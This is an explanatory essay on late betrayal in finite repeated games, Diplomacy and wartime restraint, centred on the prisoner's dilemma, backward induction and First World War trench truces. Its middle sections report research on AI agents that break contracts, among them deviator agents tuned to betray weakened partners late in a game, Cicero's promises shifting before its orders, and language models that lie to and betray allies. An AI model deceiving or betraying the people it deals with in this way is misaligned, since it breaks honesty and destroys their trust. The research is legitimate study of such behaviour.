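# Endgame betrayal in finite games and the reciprocity that sustains restraint in war

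## How a known ending weakens the incentive to keep agreements

Endgame betrayal means breaking an agreement late in the parties' dealings, when the injured party has little time or strength left to respond. Game theorists, who analyze choices whose results depend on what other people choose, have worked on the problem since the early 1950s. It also arises in the board game Diplomacy and is relevant to the conduct of war. Restraint in war means not using an available weapon or method, or sparing people one could harm, because of a rule or an understanding. For example, an army shows restraint when it has poison gas but leaves it unused because each side expects the other to do the same.

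A common explanation of restraint in war is reciprocity, in which each side answers restraint with restraint and violation with violation. Because the reply comes later, it can deter a violation today only if the war will still be going on and the victim will still be able to reply. Many of the consequences can be worked out with simple arithmetic, and they differ between endings that look alike.

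### Ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players with no binding agreement choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. A player who defects gains at the other's expense. The table shows the points, with the row player's listed first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

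Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defection is therefore the better move whatever the other player does, and two players who both see this end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. The same is true of any payoffs ranked in this order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in early 1950. The colleagues did not defect in every round. John Nash, commenting on a draft of the report, distinguished between a game with a set number of rounds and one that may always continue, a distinction that has shaped the subject ever since.

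Suppose two players know that they will play exactly ten rounds and that only their total points count. Each would earn 30 points if both always cooperated and 10 if both always defected. In round 10, there is no later round in which to reward or punish anyone, so both defect, as they would in a single game. Both can foresee this in round 9. Cooperating in round 9 would make sense only if it led the other player to cooperate in round 10, and it cannot, so both defect in round 9 too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. Solving a game this way, from its last round to its first, is called backward induction.

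A player whose partner will cooperate to the end can defect in round 10 alone and finish with 32 instead of 30. A partner who expects this does better to defect from round 9, which yields 24 + 5 + 1 = 30, than to cooperate through round 9 and defect alongside the other player in round 10, which yields 27 + 1 = 28. Constant defection by both players is the game's only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies in which each is a best reply to the other from every point the game could reach, including points the players never reach.

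How much this argument proves about people is disputed. It requires each player to expect defection even after nine rounds in which the other has always cooperated. Some philosophers conclude that its assumptions are self-defeating, because a player who cooperates "irrationally" at the start gives the other a reason to doubt them, and both then score better. *Backward-Induction Arguments* restores the induction for ideal players by reading the conditions on rationality as claims about what players would do at any point they might reach, but concedes that little follows for ordinary, imperfect players. The stakes are also small. Betrayal in the last round is worth 2 points on a total of 30, and for players who are indifferent to differences of that size, cooperating until the last few rounds is stable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, in practice, people in long games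 of fixed length behave much like people in games of uncertain length until the final few rounds. This late fall in cooperation, called the endgame effect, is a safer prediction than a collapse of cooperation from the first move.

### When the game may always continue

Now remove the last round. After every round the game goes on with probability d, the continuation probability, and otherwise stops. The expected length is 1/(1 − d) rounds. Let the opponent be one who never forgives, cooperating until the first defection and defecting ever after. Steady cooperation with this opponent is worth 3/(1 − d) in expectation. A defection now brings 5 at once and then 1 in each later round, of which the player can expect d/(1 − d). Cooperation is at least as good when

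3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d).

Multiplying through by (1 − d) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, and hence

d ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

At the threshold the game lasts two rounds on average. At d = 0.9 it lasts ten, the same as the fixed game above, but the incentives are very different. A player who cooperates expects 30 more points, and one who defects expects 5 + 9 = 14. These figures are the same in every round, because a player who has reached round 10 still expects nine more. The weight that expected later dealings have in a present choice is usually called the shadow of the future. It shrinks every round in the fixed game but stays constant here.

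The threshold of 0.5 applies when the opponent punishes defection as hard as the game allows. Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, punishes less. A player can defect and get 5, cooperate in the next round and get 0 while the opponent retaliates, and then return to mutual cooperation. Cooperating in both rounds is at least as good only if 3 + 3d ≥ 5, so d must be at least two thirds. Even above the threshold, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, because two players who expect each other always to defect have no reason to cooperate at any value of d.

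Cooperation need not unravel just because real relationships eventually end. If both parties know they cannot meet more than a trillion times, the induction can start from the trillionth meeting. But a game with a constant d has no such upper bound, and in life people seldom know the exact round at which their future becomes too short to matter, let alone know that the other party has worked out the same round.

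Even without a last round, a falling chance that the game will continue can have the same effect as a deadline. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, construct an endless game whose continuation probability falls towards 0.5 without reaching it. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives 0, and a lone cooperator loses 3. If a lone defector gets 5, constant defection is the only equilibrium outcome, however slowly the probability falls. If a lone defector gets 4, cooperation is possible when the probability falls slowly enough. The threshold formula gives (5 − 2)/(5 − 0) = 0.6 in the first case, and the probability eventually falls below that level. In the second case it gives (4 − 2)/(4 − 0) = 0.5, which the probability never reaches. Comparing the value of the remaining future with the temptation to defect is therefore more useful than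 asking whether a dealing is finite.

### Fixed dates, random stops and eliminations

A dealing can end on a date that everyone knows in advance. The ten-round game is the pure case, and fixed-length training of AI agents is another. Researchers call one complete run of a game or task an episode: it goes from start to finish, after which the score is final and the situation resets. Jiralerspong and Gidel (2023), in *AI4GCC*, a comment on a competition in which simulated countries negotiate over climate policy, point out that episodes of fixed length invite exactly the unravelling described above, and suggest drawing the length at random instead. (What agents really learn under time limits is a separate, empirical question.)

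A random stopping point has the same effect as the continuation probability. The parties know the game will end but not when, so they cannot identify a round in which betrayal is safe.

Elimination or outright victory differs from both, because the victim's future ends first and the betrayer goes on playing. For example, if d = 0.9, well above the threshold, a defection against the unforgiving opponent gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in each of nine expected later rounds, 18 in all. But if the defection may also knock the victim out, the betrayer would then go on earning 3 points a round without them. If the victim survives to retaliate with probability s, the expected loss is 18s, and betrayal is worthwhile when s is below one in nine. In this illustration, neither party needs to know when the game will end, so concealing the last round, which is a sensible remedy for a fixed date,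 does not protect an ally who has become too weak to hit back. The weak party also has less reason to keep faith, since someone who expects to be gone soon has little future left to lose.

Bachrach and Kramár (2022), researchers at the AI company DeepMind, found this pattern in software agents that play Diplomacy. In *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, agents trained over many games against opponents that punish broken contracts kept nearly all of their own contracts. They broke the few others late in the game, when the immediate gain was high and the other side had little ability to retaliate.

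### Why cooperation can survive a known last round

Backward induction requires the players to be certain about each other, and a little doubt can stop it. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) keeps the number of rounds fixed and known, but one player, Column, thinks there is a small chance that the other, Row, can only play tit for tat. Row is in fact a calculating player. If Row defects while Column has been cooperating, Column learns this at once, the induction takes hold, and both defect for the rest of the game. Row can delay this by imitating tit for tat, and does so while many rounds remain because the imitation is worth more than one temptation payoff. Column also gains from cooperating, because a long run of cooperation outweighs the loss from one betrayal near the end.

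Kreps and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of rounds in which either player defects, and this bound does not grow with the length of the game. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, rescaled to fit their formula, and a one-in-ten chance that Row is a tit-for-tat player, Row is certain to imitate tit-for-tat as long as more than 62 rounds remain. If the chance is one in a hundred, the figure is 602 rounds. The bound therefore confines betrayal to the last part of a game of several thousand rounds, but it guarantees no cooperation in a game of ten. Kreps and colleagues stress, however, that their bounds are loose and that defection may begin much later.

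The doubt can be very indirect. Row may keep up the act even if Column knows it is an act, provided that Row is unsure whether Column knows. The doubt can also concern the length of the game. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds already makes cooperation possible. But if the only uncertainty is whether one particular player enjoys mutual cooperation, constant defection remains the sole outcome. The result of Kreps and colleagues requires that uncertainty on both sides, and even then some equilibria contain no lasting cooperation. So the model explains how cooperation can hold until late in a fixed game without showing that it must. It seems to predict fairly well in the laboratory, where Andreoni and Miller tested it directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

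Cooperation can also survive between players who have no doubts, if the single round has more than one equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma has only one, so the last round cannot serve as a threat, because both players will defect in it whatever happened before. Now suppose the players have a third move, "fight". A player who fights scores −2 whatever the other does, and a player who cooperates or defects against a fighter scores −4. Mutual defection at 1 each is still an equilibrium, and so is mutual fighting at −2 each, since neither player gains by stopping alone. If the two play twice, they can have an understanding that they will both defect in round 2 if they both cooperated in round 1, and will otherwise both fight. Keeping to the understanding earns 3 + 1 = 4, while defecting in round 1 earns 5 − 2 = 3. Cooperation in round 1 is then stable, and the threat is credible because a player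 who expects the other to fight does best by fighting too.

Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved the general result that, under weak conditions, a long enough finite game has subgame-perfect equilibria whose average payoffs come arbitrarily close to any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what they could secure alone. Their condition, as they restate it in the later synthesis, is that every player has two different equilibrium payoffs in the single round. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, weakened this condition, since one player with two such payoffs may be enough to start a chain in which the others become open to punishment one after another. In the synthesis, Benoit and Krishna treat any repeated game as a long stretch of play followed by an "end-game", and show that cooperation in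 the long stretch depends on whether the end-game holds a severe enough threat. The end-game's payoffs can be tiny relative to the total and still stop the unravelling. Applied to people, this means that a known final date weakens cooperation far less if a severe and credible punishment is still possible at the end or afterwards.

Onlookers are one source of such a threat. A betrayal in round 10 of the original game gains 2 points, but if two later partners then refuse to cooperate, the betrayer loses 2 points with each and ends up worse off. This threat depends on reputation, which is what others, including those who only watched, expect of someone based on past conduct. It works only if the onlookers will have later dealings with the betrayer.

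Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) show this effect formally in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, using a game in which strangers meet in pairs, never twice, and one of them can give the other a benefit b at a smaller cost c. Each player alternates between giving and receiving. If the whole population faces the same known last round, nobody ever gives in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, even when everyone sees every act. A good reputation has no future value in the last round, so nobody gives then, which removes the reason to give in the round before, and so on back to the first. If there is no last round, a public record can sustain giving as long as γ ≥ c/b, where γ is the weight of the next round relative to the present one. A giver loses c now to stay eligible for b in the next round, so γb must be at least c. Truthful gossip from recipients can replace the public record, but giving collapses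 again if only the two people involved know what happened.

### The rules of Diplomacy

Diplomacy, which Allan Calhamer devised in 1954 and published in 1959, is a board game in which seven players each command a great power in the Europe of 1901. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player may keep one army or fleet for each centre they hold. Players begin each turn with talks, which may be private, and they can promise anything because no promise is binding. They then write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at the same time. There are no dice and all units are equally strong, so a player needs the support of a second unit to dislodge a defender, and that unit often belongs to a neighbour. A player who loses every centre is eliminated, and one who holds 18 wins alone. The surviving players may also agree to share a draw, as they do in about half of all games. The organisers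 of a tournament or an experiment may set a final game year, after which they score the position on the board.

In Diplomacy, a fixed final year works like the last round of a ten-round game, because a promise broken on the last turn can't be punished on the board. Solo victory and elimination can also make the ending lopsided. Once the players have divided the neutral centres early on, each can gain a centre only by taking it from another, so a successful attack on an ally tends to strengthen the attacker and reduce the force available for retaliation. The prospect of a draw discourages betrayal, since a draw needs the consent of the players who might have been betrayed. These incentives apply to a single game among players who will not meet again. Bachrach and Kramár suggest that repeated interaction across several games, or a system for tracking trust and reputation, may be necessary to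 keep cooperation from eroding.

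## The case from Diplomacy that finite games reward late betrayal

If the safest moments for betrayal in Diplomacy come mostly towards the end of a game, the most successful players should be those who keep their word for a long time and then break it. The best evidence for this comes from software agents, because researchers can run tens of thousands of games, add or remove punishment, and count every breach. The evidence on people is much weaker. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) reports the full experiments that Bachrach and Kramár summarize.

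### Contracts between software agents

Kramár and colleagues started with an agent that already played well without talking. It uses two neural networks. The policy network predicts the moves a player is likely to make in any position, and the value network estimates each player's chance of winning from there. Both networks learned first from records of human games and then through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to improve its score. The researchers then let agents make contracts with each other about the coming turn.

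The researchers tried two sets of negotiating rules. Under Mutual Proposal, two players can agree only to a one-turn peace, during which neither may move into a province the other occupies, enter or hold a supply centre the other owns, or help anyone else do so. The contract takes effect if both propose it. Under Propose-Choose, a contract fixes both players' exact orders for the turn. Each player may offer one contract to each of the others but must then choose one partner, and the deal holds only if both pick the same contract.

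To judge a contract, an agent simulates the next turn with and without it. Under Propose-Choose, the agent looks for the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains, a standard called the Nash bargaining solution. For example, a deal that adds 4 percentage points to each side's chance of winning (product 16) beats one that adds 7 points to one side and 1 to the other (product 7). An offer that mostly benefits the proposer therefore tends to lose to a more balanced one.

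Baseline Negotiators, agents that always keep their contracts, won up to 2.49 times as often under Propose-Choose as agents that could not communicate, and up to 56% more often under Mutual Proposal. The advantage grew with the number of communicating players, since each had more possible partners.

Players can also exploit contracts this valuable by breaking them. A Simple Deviator signs contracts like a Baseline Negotiator but then chooses its moves as if it had signed nothing. A Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will keep the contract, simulates the next turn, and compares the best move that breaks the contract with the best move that keeps it. It then plays whichever gives it the better chance of winning. In 10,000 games for each mix of players, deviators won up to about three times as often as Baseline Negotiators.

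Both kinds of deviator could break contracts from the first turn, and the Conditional Deviator did so whenever it saw even a slight advantage. A Baseline Negotiator keeps signing contracts with a player who has just cheated it, so a betrayer has the same incentives on every turn as in a last round and no reason to wait for the end.

### How punishment postpones betrayal

The researchers then gave the victims two ways to respond. In one, players called Binary Negotiators refuse all further contracts with a player who has broken one with them. This alone greatly reduced the Conditional Deviators' advantage, and reversed it in some mixes of players.

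Sanctioning Agents go further and try to make the deviator lose. An ordinary agent picks the move that gives it the highest estimated chance of winning, V(own). After a breach, a Sanctioning Agent picks the move that maximises

V(own) − α × V(deviator),

where α sets the weight it puts on hurting the deviator. The experiments used α = 1. Suppose one move would leave the Sanctioning Agent with a 20% chance of winning and the deviator with 30%, while another would leave them with 17% and 22%. The scores are −10 and −5, so the agent chooses the second move and gives up 3 points of its own chances to take 8 from the deviator. It keeps this up for the rest of the game. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered Conditional Deviators, the deviators won much less often than they did.

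Retaliating sets a player back, so a human victim who cares only about winning may do better to let a betrayal go. Sanctioning Agents are designed to punish and can't reconsider, so their threat is credible even when carrying it out hurts them. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that a population of such agents would be only nearly stable if its members could learn. Sanctions hurt the punisher more as more players break contracts, and agents might start to break contracts themselves or stop punishing others. Only the player whose contract was broken punishes the betrayer, and everyone else carries on as before, so the experiment leaves out most of the effects reputation could have.

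### The agent that waits

A betrayer has one good opportunity per game against a victim who never forgives, so it has to choose the moment well. The Learned Deviator is an agent tuned to choose that moment. It behaves like a Baseline Negotiator until two conditions hold on the same turn, then like a Conditional Deviator for the rest of the game.

Betrayal requires the immediate gain to be above one threshold and remaining opponent strength to be below another. The immediate gain is the estimated chance of winning after the best contract-breaking move minus the estimated chance after the best contract-keeping move. Remaining opponent strength measures how much the betrayer has to fear from retaliation.

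To measure opponent strength, the agent looks at the position its breach would lead to and finds the contract partner with the best chance of winning from there. It compares that partner's chance with the combined chance of everyone else apart from the betrayer, and takes the smaller figure. At the start of a game with seven equal players, each has a chance of about 14%, so the measure is the partner's 14% rather than the other five players' 71%. If the betrayer has grown to 60%, its strongest partner has 5% and the others share 35%, the measure is 5%. It is also 5% if the betrayer has 50%, the partner 45% and everyone else 5%. The partner is strong in that case, but the contest is already between the two of them, so the partner has every reason to attack anyway and betrayal provokes little additional hostility.

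The researchers searched a grid of possible thresholds. For each combination, one Learned Deviator played more than 40,000 games against six Sanctioning Agents. The table shows the results for the best settings.

| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
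| Games with a breach that the deviator won | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Advantage in wins over a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |

Dividing the averages puts the breach about 81% of the way through a game under Mutual Proposal and 85% under Propose-Choose. This timing is the core of the case for late betrayal because it came from a search over thresholds, not from an instruction to be honest early and betray late. The search could have settled on thresholds that let the agent cheat almost at once, as the Conditional Deviator does, but against committed punishers the most successful settings made it wait.

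However, the reward for waiting was tiny. The 1.7% is a relative difference. If every game had a single winner, a Sanctioning Agent would win about 14.2% of games and the Learned Deviator about 14.5%, or roughly one extra win in 400 games. The 53% success rate is a poor measure of the value of betrayal, because the agent betrayed others only from favourable positions and might have won many of those games without doing so.

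### Late betrayal without a clock

The Learned Deviator's decision to deviate depends only on the gain and the other players' strength, both estimated from the position on the board, and not on the number of turns left. If a partner collapsed on turn 20 and the gain was large enough, the agent would deviate then. Breaches come late because weak partners and two-way contests are more common late in the game.

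The mechanism is therefore closer to elimination than to backward induction. On average, 17 to 19 turns remained after the breach, which left plenty of time for retaliation by anyone still strong enough to attempt it. We would not expect players to betray that early if betrayal were safe only on the final turn.

Betrayals may fall close to the end partly because they help to end the game. A successful attack on an ally can carry the attacker to 18 supply centres, which ends the game, and the deviator went on to win in just over half of the games with a breach. Counting back from the last turn of such a game makes the betrayal look like a response to the approaching end when it helped to cause it. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to set the final turn themselves and see whether the timing of breaches changed with it.

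In addition, the agent could learn only the two thresholds, because its policy and value networks stayed frozen. It could not learn to make a partner dependent on it, or to offer contracts meant mainly to leave a border undefended. The Sanctioning Agents could not learn to be wary of a partner who was about to become dominant. The 1.7% figure might therefore be higher with more flexible betrayers or lower with more flexible victims. The result shows that a very simple rule for timing betrayal can slightly beat a fixed punishment, but not how learning agents in general behave as a game nears its end.

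### What records of human games can show

Kramár and colleagues call the similarity with people striking. They write that human players sometimes keep their promises until a crucial betrayal late in the game, citing *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015). That study examines how people talk before they betray a friend, but it was not designed to show when in a game they do it.

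Niculae and colleagues collected 249 games with 145,000 messages from two online platforms. They identified friendships from the players' orders, since supporting another player's unit is clearly a friendly act. They counted a friendship as established if it included at least two consecutive and reciprocated friendly acts and lasted at least three seasons (a season is half a game year). If at least two hostile acts followed, they counted the friendship as ending in betrayal and labeled the player who committed the first hostile act the betrayer.

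The researchers then numbered the seasons backwards from the betrayal, so that season 1 held the last friendly act. This shows what changes as a betrayal approaches, but it puts a betrayal in 1903 at the same point as one in 1912. They also paired each betrayal with a lasting friendship of similar length at a similar distance from the start of the game. They did this to remove the effect of the date and isolate the effect of language, but it also removes any tendency to betray late.

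In their data, a friendship two seasons old ended with a probability of 35%, compared with 23% for pairs who had helped each other for ten or more seasons. Ten seasons are five game years, so the long friendships had all reached at least the middle of the decade. If allies became more dangerous with each year, one might expect the probability to rise. However, lasting friendships are not a random sample, because fragile alliances fail early. The "ten or more" category is also so broad that it could easily hide a sharp rise in the last season or two. The lower probability is therefore evidence against a steady decay of trust, but it doesn't rule out an endgame effect.

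In friendships heading for betrayal, the victims' messages contained more words about future plans, such as "next" and "thereafter", than the betrayers' did. Niculae and colleagues suggest that the betrayer probably knows the cooperation has no future. In repeated-game terms, the two players would then have different horizons for the same relationship. Betrayers also sounded more positive than players in lasting friendships. These signs were faint. A statistical model that combined them distinguished friendships that ended in betrayal from lasting ones 57% of the time, against 52% by chance.

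Peskov, Cheng and colleagues came closer to the question in *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020) by asking players to label their own lies. Across twelve games and 17,289 messages, senders marked each message as truthful or deceptive before sending it, and recipients recorded whether they believed it. About 5% were lies, and recipients believed most of them. A lie is not the same as a betrayal, since a player can deceive someone about a third party or attack an ally without saying anything false. Still, counting lies by game year would be a good start.

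Peskov and colleagues plot the number of successful lies in one game, and the result seems at first to support the case. The number peaked in 1907, when the players thought the game was about to end. Italy had become too strong to contain, and the other four survivors had joined forces against it. Italy falsely assured each of them separately that it accepted a five-way draw. They believed it despite its record, and Italy then attacked and knocked Austria out.

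But the game did not end in 1907. It ran for ten game years, and the remaining four players eventually shared the prize with Italy. The victims had expected the game to end, while Italy knew there would be more turns because it was planning to play them. Italy made the others believe that the last round had come, so they stopped defending themselves. It did not betray them because it faced a last round itself and concluded that nothing could punish it. The belief that a game is nearly over can thus make people easier to betray, as well as more willing to betray others.

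In a message from another game, a player used a fixed ending in a similar way. The player apologised for an earlier attack and proposed that he or she and the recipient stop France together, so that the survivors could share a draw when the game reached its hard limit in 1910. The sender marked the message as a lie and was using the final date as bait, because a draw among survivors is a plausible reason for weak players to cooperate.

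The players' incentives complicate any general conclusion. Peskov and colleagues paid at least $40 for finishing a game, $24 to the winner or to be split among those who drew, and $10 to the player with the most successful lies. The last payment rewarded deception regardless of its effect on the game. Many of the players also belonged to an established community whose members play each other again. In one exchange, Italy claimed to have a reputation in the hobby for sincerity, and marked that message as a lie too. Italy would have had little reason to invent this reputation unless reputations mattered to someone beyond the current game.

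The human evidence from these two studies is thin. One removed the game date by design, and the other shows a late peak of lies in a single game that did not end as expected. Neither analysis measures how the rate of betrayal changes as the end approaches, though experienced players may well be right that the best betrayals come late.

### Cicero and the fixed final year

Games that stop on an announced date would be a cleaner test, and Meta's Cicero, the best-known AI player of Diplomacy, took part in many of them. Cicero negotiates with people in ordinary English. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues entered it anonymously in 40 games of an online league and reported the results in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). Cicero scored more than twice the human players' average and finished in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

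According to the supplement to Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), each game stopped at the end of 1908 unless it had already finished. That allowed at most eight game years, or sixteen turns of ordinary movement. Each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of the number of supply centres they held at the end.

This scoring gives a player a strong reason to seize a centre on the last turn. Suppose three survivors hold 12, 12 and 10 centres. The squares are 144, 144 and 100, so a player with 12 centres receives 144/388, or 37%. If that player takes a centre from an ally who also holds 12, the holdings become 13, 11 and 10, and the player's share rises to 169/390, or 43%. The ally can't retaliate, because there is no next turn. Breaking one promise gains the player 6 percentage points of the total score, whereas the Learned Deviator needed several hundred games to gain one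 extra win.

Cicero is an awkward subject for a study of planned betrayal, however, because it does not commit to an attack years in advance and then write messages to conceal it. Each turn, a planning component first chooses the moves that Cicero intends to make, and a language model then writes messages that fit them. Bakhtin and colleagues say that this maximises Cicero's honesty about the current turn, at some risk of revealing too much to an enemy. But Cicero recalculates its plan every time it sends or receives a message and plays the latest version at the end of the turn, so a promise that was sincere early in the negotiations can be broken by the time the orders go in. When Cicero's plans for later turns shape its messages, those plans come from a model that imitates people.

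In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured how often Cicero's actions differed from its words. They ran 24 games, each with two to four human players and copies of Cicero in the remaining places. Games usually ended after 14 movement turns, and Cicero won 20 of the 24. A program translated the messages into moves, and the researchers counted a commitment as broken when a move that a player had promised did not appear in the final orders.

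| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments detected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.57% |

People broke their word about twice as often as Cicero, though the exact rates are unreliable. The detector's precision was 0.51, so about half of the cases it flagged were not broken commitments, and it missed 29% of the real ones. It also counted honest changes of plan. It looked for promises of specific moves and failed to catch broken alliances, which matters most here because a late betrayal is likely to break a promise of lasting alliance. In one example, a human playing Italy agreed to work with Cicero, which was playing Turkey, and then deceived it, but the detector did not flag the deception. The rates are also averages over whole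 games, so they can't show whether betrayal rose towards the end.

The players' own labels suggest that something besides the approaching end of the game affected how often they lied. People marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies (5.3%), but only 45 of their messages to other people (2.0%). Wongkamjan and colleagues think that people lied more to Cicero because they believed it did not hold grudges. If so, they were responding to the prospect of retaliation, as the Learned Deviator did, in games where the final turn was equally close for every recipient. But Cicero was usually the strongest player, and people may have lied more to whoever was winning. They also knew that they were facing bots, could identify them fairly well by the end, and may have felt less guilt about deceiving a machine.

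In more recent work, general-purpose language models play every side. Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* describes games in which each model could send up to five messages before every round of orders. Its main finding is that the most successful models lied and betrayed their allies. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) uses a language model to sort messages by tactic, such as sharing information or proposing a move, and examines which styles go with success and how models differ from people. Both bear on how models negotiate and whether deception helps them win. However, we would expect lying to go with winning in a game that rewards a single conqueror, whether or not anyone knows when it will end.

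### Finite length and the prize for winning alone

Two perfectly loyal allies who conquer the whole board will end up with 17 centres each, one short of a solo victory, and neither can then win without taking a centre from the other. Because this would be true even if the game had no final date, the prize for winning alone is enough to make alliances break late. We can't tell from ordinary games of Diplomacy how much the prize and a final date each contribute to late betrayal.

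A change in the scoring can separate them. *Welfare Diplomacy*, a variant that Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues introduced in 2023 to study cooperation between language models, ends after a set number of years and has no single winner. Each year a player adds their supply centres minus their military units to their score. Players can all do well by disarming, but this leaves them open to attack.

Suppose a player gives up one point to keep an extra unit for a year, then uses it to seize an undefended centre from a disarmed neighbour. If the centre scores for five years before the game ends, the attack earns 5 − 1 = 4 points. If it scores only in the final year, the attack earns 1 − 1 = 0. The last turn is therefore a poor time to attack unless the player already has an idle unit. An earlier attack is worth more but leaves the neighbour time to rearm and take the centre back, so the best moment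 depends on how quickly the neighbour can respond.

This variant has a fixed ending that players know in advance, as Cicero's league did with the end of 1908. But the league scored only the final position, so a centre seized on the last turn counted as much as one held since 1901. Mukobi and colleagues found that the best language models of the time achieved high combined welfare under the new rules, although other players could exploit them. Those models cooperated even though the last year was known, and the variant's scoring gave players much less reason to save a betrayal for the end.

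## The case that expected future dealings sustain restraint in war

Armies at war have no announced final turn, and most governments expect to deal with other countries, and often with the same enemy, after the fighting stops. If an army commits a violation, the enemy can retaliate, outsiders can withdraw their aid or trust, and courts can punish the people responsible. The threat of retaliation ends once the enemy can no longer fight, but a bad reputation can outlast the war, and a prosecutor can pursue a commander for life. Because these threats last for different lengths of time, evidence that one of them restrains armies is not evidence that the other two do.

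### Truces between the trenches

The usual example of restraint between enemies comes from the Western Front of the First World War. Tony Ashworth, a British sociologist, reconstructed daily life there using diaries, letters and reminiscences from nearly all of the 57 British divisions. According to his *Trench Warfare 1914-18* (1980), large battles took up only about a tenth of soldiers' time in combat. The rest was small-scale fighting that left soldiers some choice about how hard to fight, and in many sectors the two sides avoided harming each other. Ashworth called this "live and let live". Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) made it the leading historical case of cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

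The players in Axelrod's account are battalions of about a thousand men, facing each other across 100 to 400 yards of open ground. Each could shoot to kill or shoot to miss. Axelrod argues that shooting to kill was the better choice on any given day, because a weaker enemy would be less dangerous if headquarters ordered a major battle in the sector. But both battalions preferred mutual restraint to mutual killing. Two units in mobile warfare might meet only once, but the same small units faced each other in the trenches for long periods, so each could make its conduct depend on the other's.

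Restraint often began with shared routines. In November 1914, both sides collected their rations after dark, and the front went quiet at that hour. Bad weather also stopped the shooting, which sometimes didn't resume when the weather improved. Some units arranged truces by shouting across the lines, but commanders court-martialled several soldiers and punished whole battalions, so open agreements became rare. Tacit agreements were harder to suppress. One soldier wrote in 1915 that it would be easy to shell the road behind the German trenches, which was crowded with ration wagons and water carts. His side generally left it alone because the Germans could do the same to theirs.

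Each side also had to show that it was holding back by choice. German snipers fired at a spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it, and gunners placed a few accurate shots to show what they could do. Routine firing signalled that they meant no harm, because it sounded like an attack to headquarters but let the men opposite know exactly when to take cover. A German soldier recalled a British "evening gun" that fired at seven o'clock, always at the same target, so punctually that men could set their watches by it.

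When one side went too far, the other often retaliated more harshly than tit for tat would require. A British officer reported that the Germans sent back three rifle grenades for every one they received, so his men used theirs only when the Germans became particularly noisy. Axelrod thinks such exchanges usually died down because many shots missed and the side that had started the trouble could decline to escalate.

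Troop rotation threatened these understandings. About every eight days, a battalion changed places with another billeted behind the line. On its last day in the trenches, it could have attacked and left its replacement to face the retaliation, much like a player who defects in the final round of a game of fixed length. But the departing battalion could usually expect to return, which discouraged such an attack. It also explained the local arrangements to the newcomers, who continued them, so a sector's arrangements could outlast any one unit's stay.

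The artillery was a more persistent problem because gunners well behind the line were less exposed to retaliation. The infantry therefore tried to win over the artillery's forward observers, sometimes with gifts of food, and asked new observers not to start trouble.

Raids finally destroyed the system of truces. Headquarters could not easily tell whether soldiers were shooting to kill, and one unit kept a coil of German wire so that it could send in a piece whenever it had to prove it had patrolled no man's land. Raids were harder to fake, because the men came back with prisoners or with casualties that proved they had tried. Between ten and two hundred men would enter the enemy's trenches to kill or capture the soldiers there. After a raid, neither side knew when or where the retaliation would come, and headquarters could order that too. The British command wanted to show its French allies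 that it was doing its share and expected raids to improve morale and wear down the enemy, but it had not set out to end the truces.

### Objections to the prisoner's dilemma reading

Simon Jones, a historian of the war, calls the Christmas truce of 1914 "utterly atypical" in *Understanding the 1914 Christmas Truce*, and StrategyPage's *Book Review* of Terri Blom Crocker's history reports that the truce was far more limited than most people believe. This matters less for Ashworth's argument, which concerns quiet sectors over several years. A more serious complication is that such sectors were usually held by what Ashworth calls "non-elite" troops, as Bristol Radical History Group's *The Christmas Truce(s)* points out. If elite units in similar trenches fought harder, long contact with the same enemy was not enough to produce restraint.

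The statistician Andrew Gelman argues in *Methodology as ideology* (2008) that soldiers on the Western Front were generally not in a prisoner's dilemma, because holding fire immediately reduced their own risk. The political scientist Joanne Gowa made a similar objection in a 1986 review of Axelrod's book. In a post on Good Authority, a political science site, Gelman adds that he relied on the same secondary source as Axelrod, and that commanders had to manipulate the situation to get their men to shoot.

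In the payoffs used earlier, attacking an opponent who holds back earns 5, while holding back as well earns 3. If shooting draws immediate fire, attacking might earn only 2. Holding back is then the better choice even in the last round, so expected future dealings aren't needed to explain restraint.

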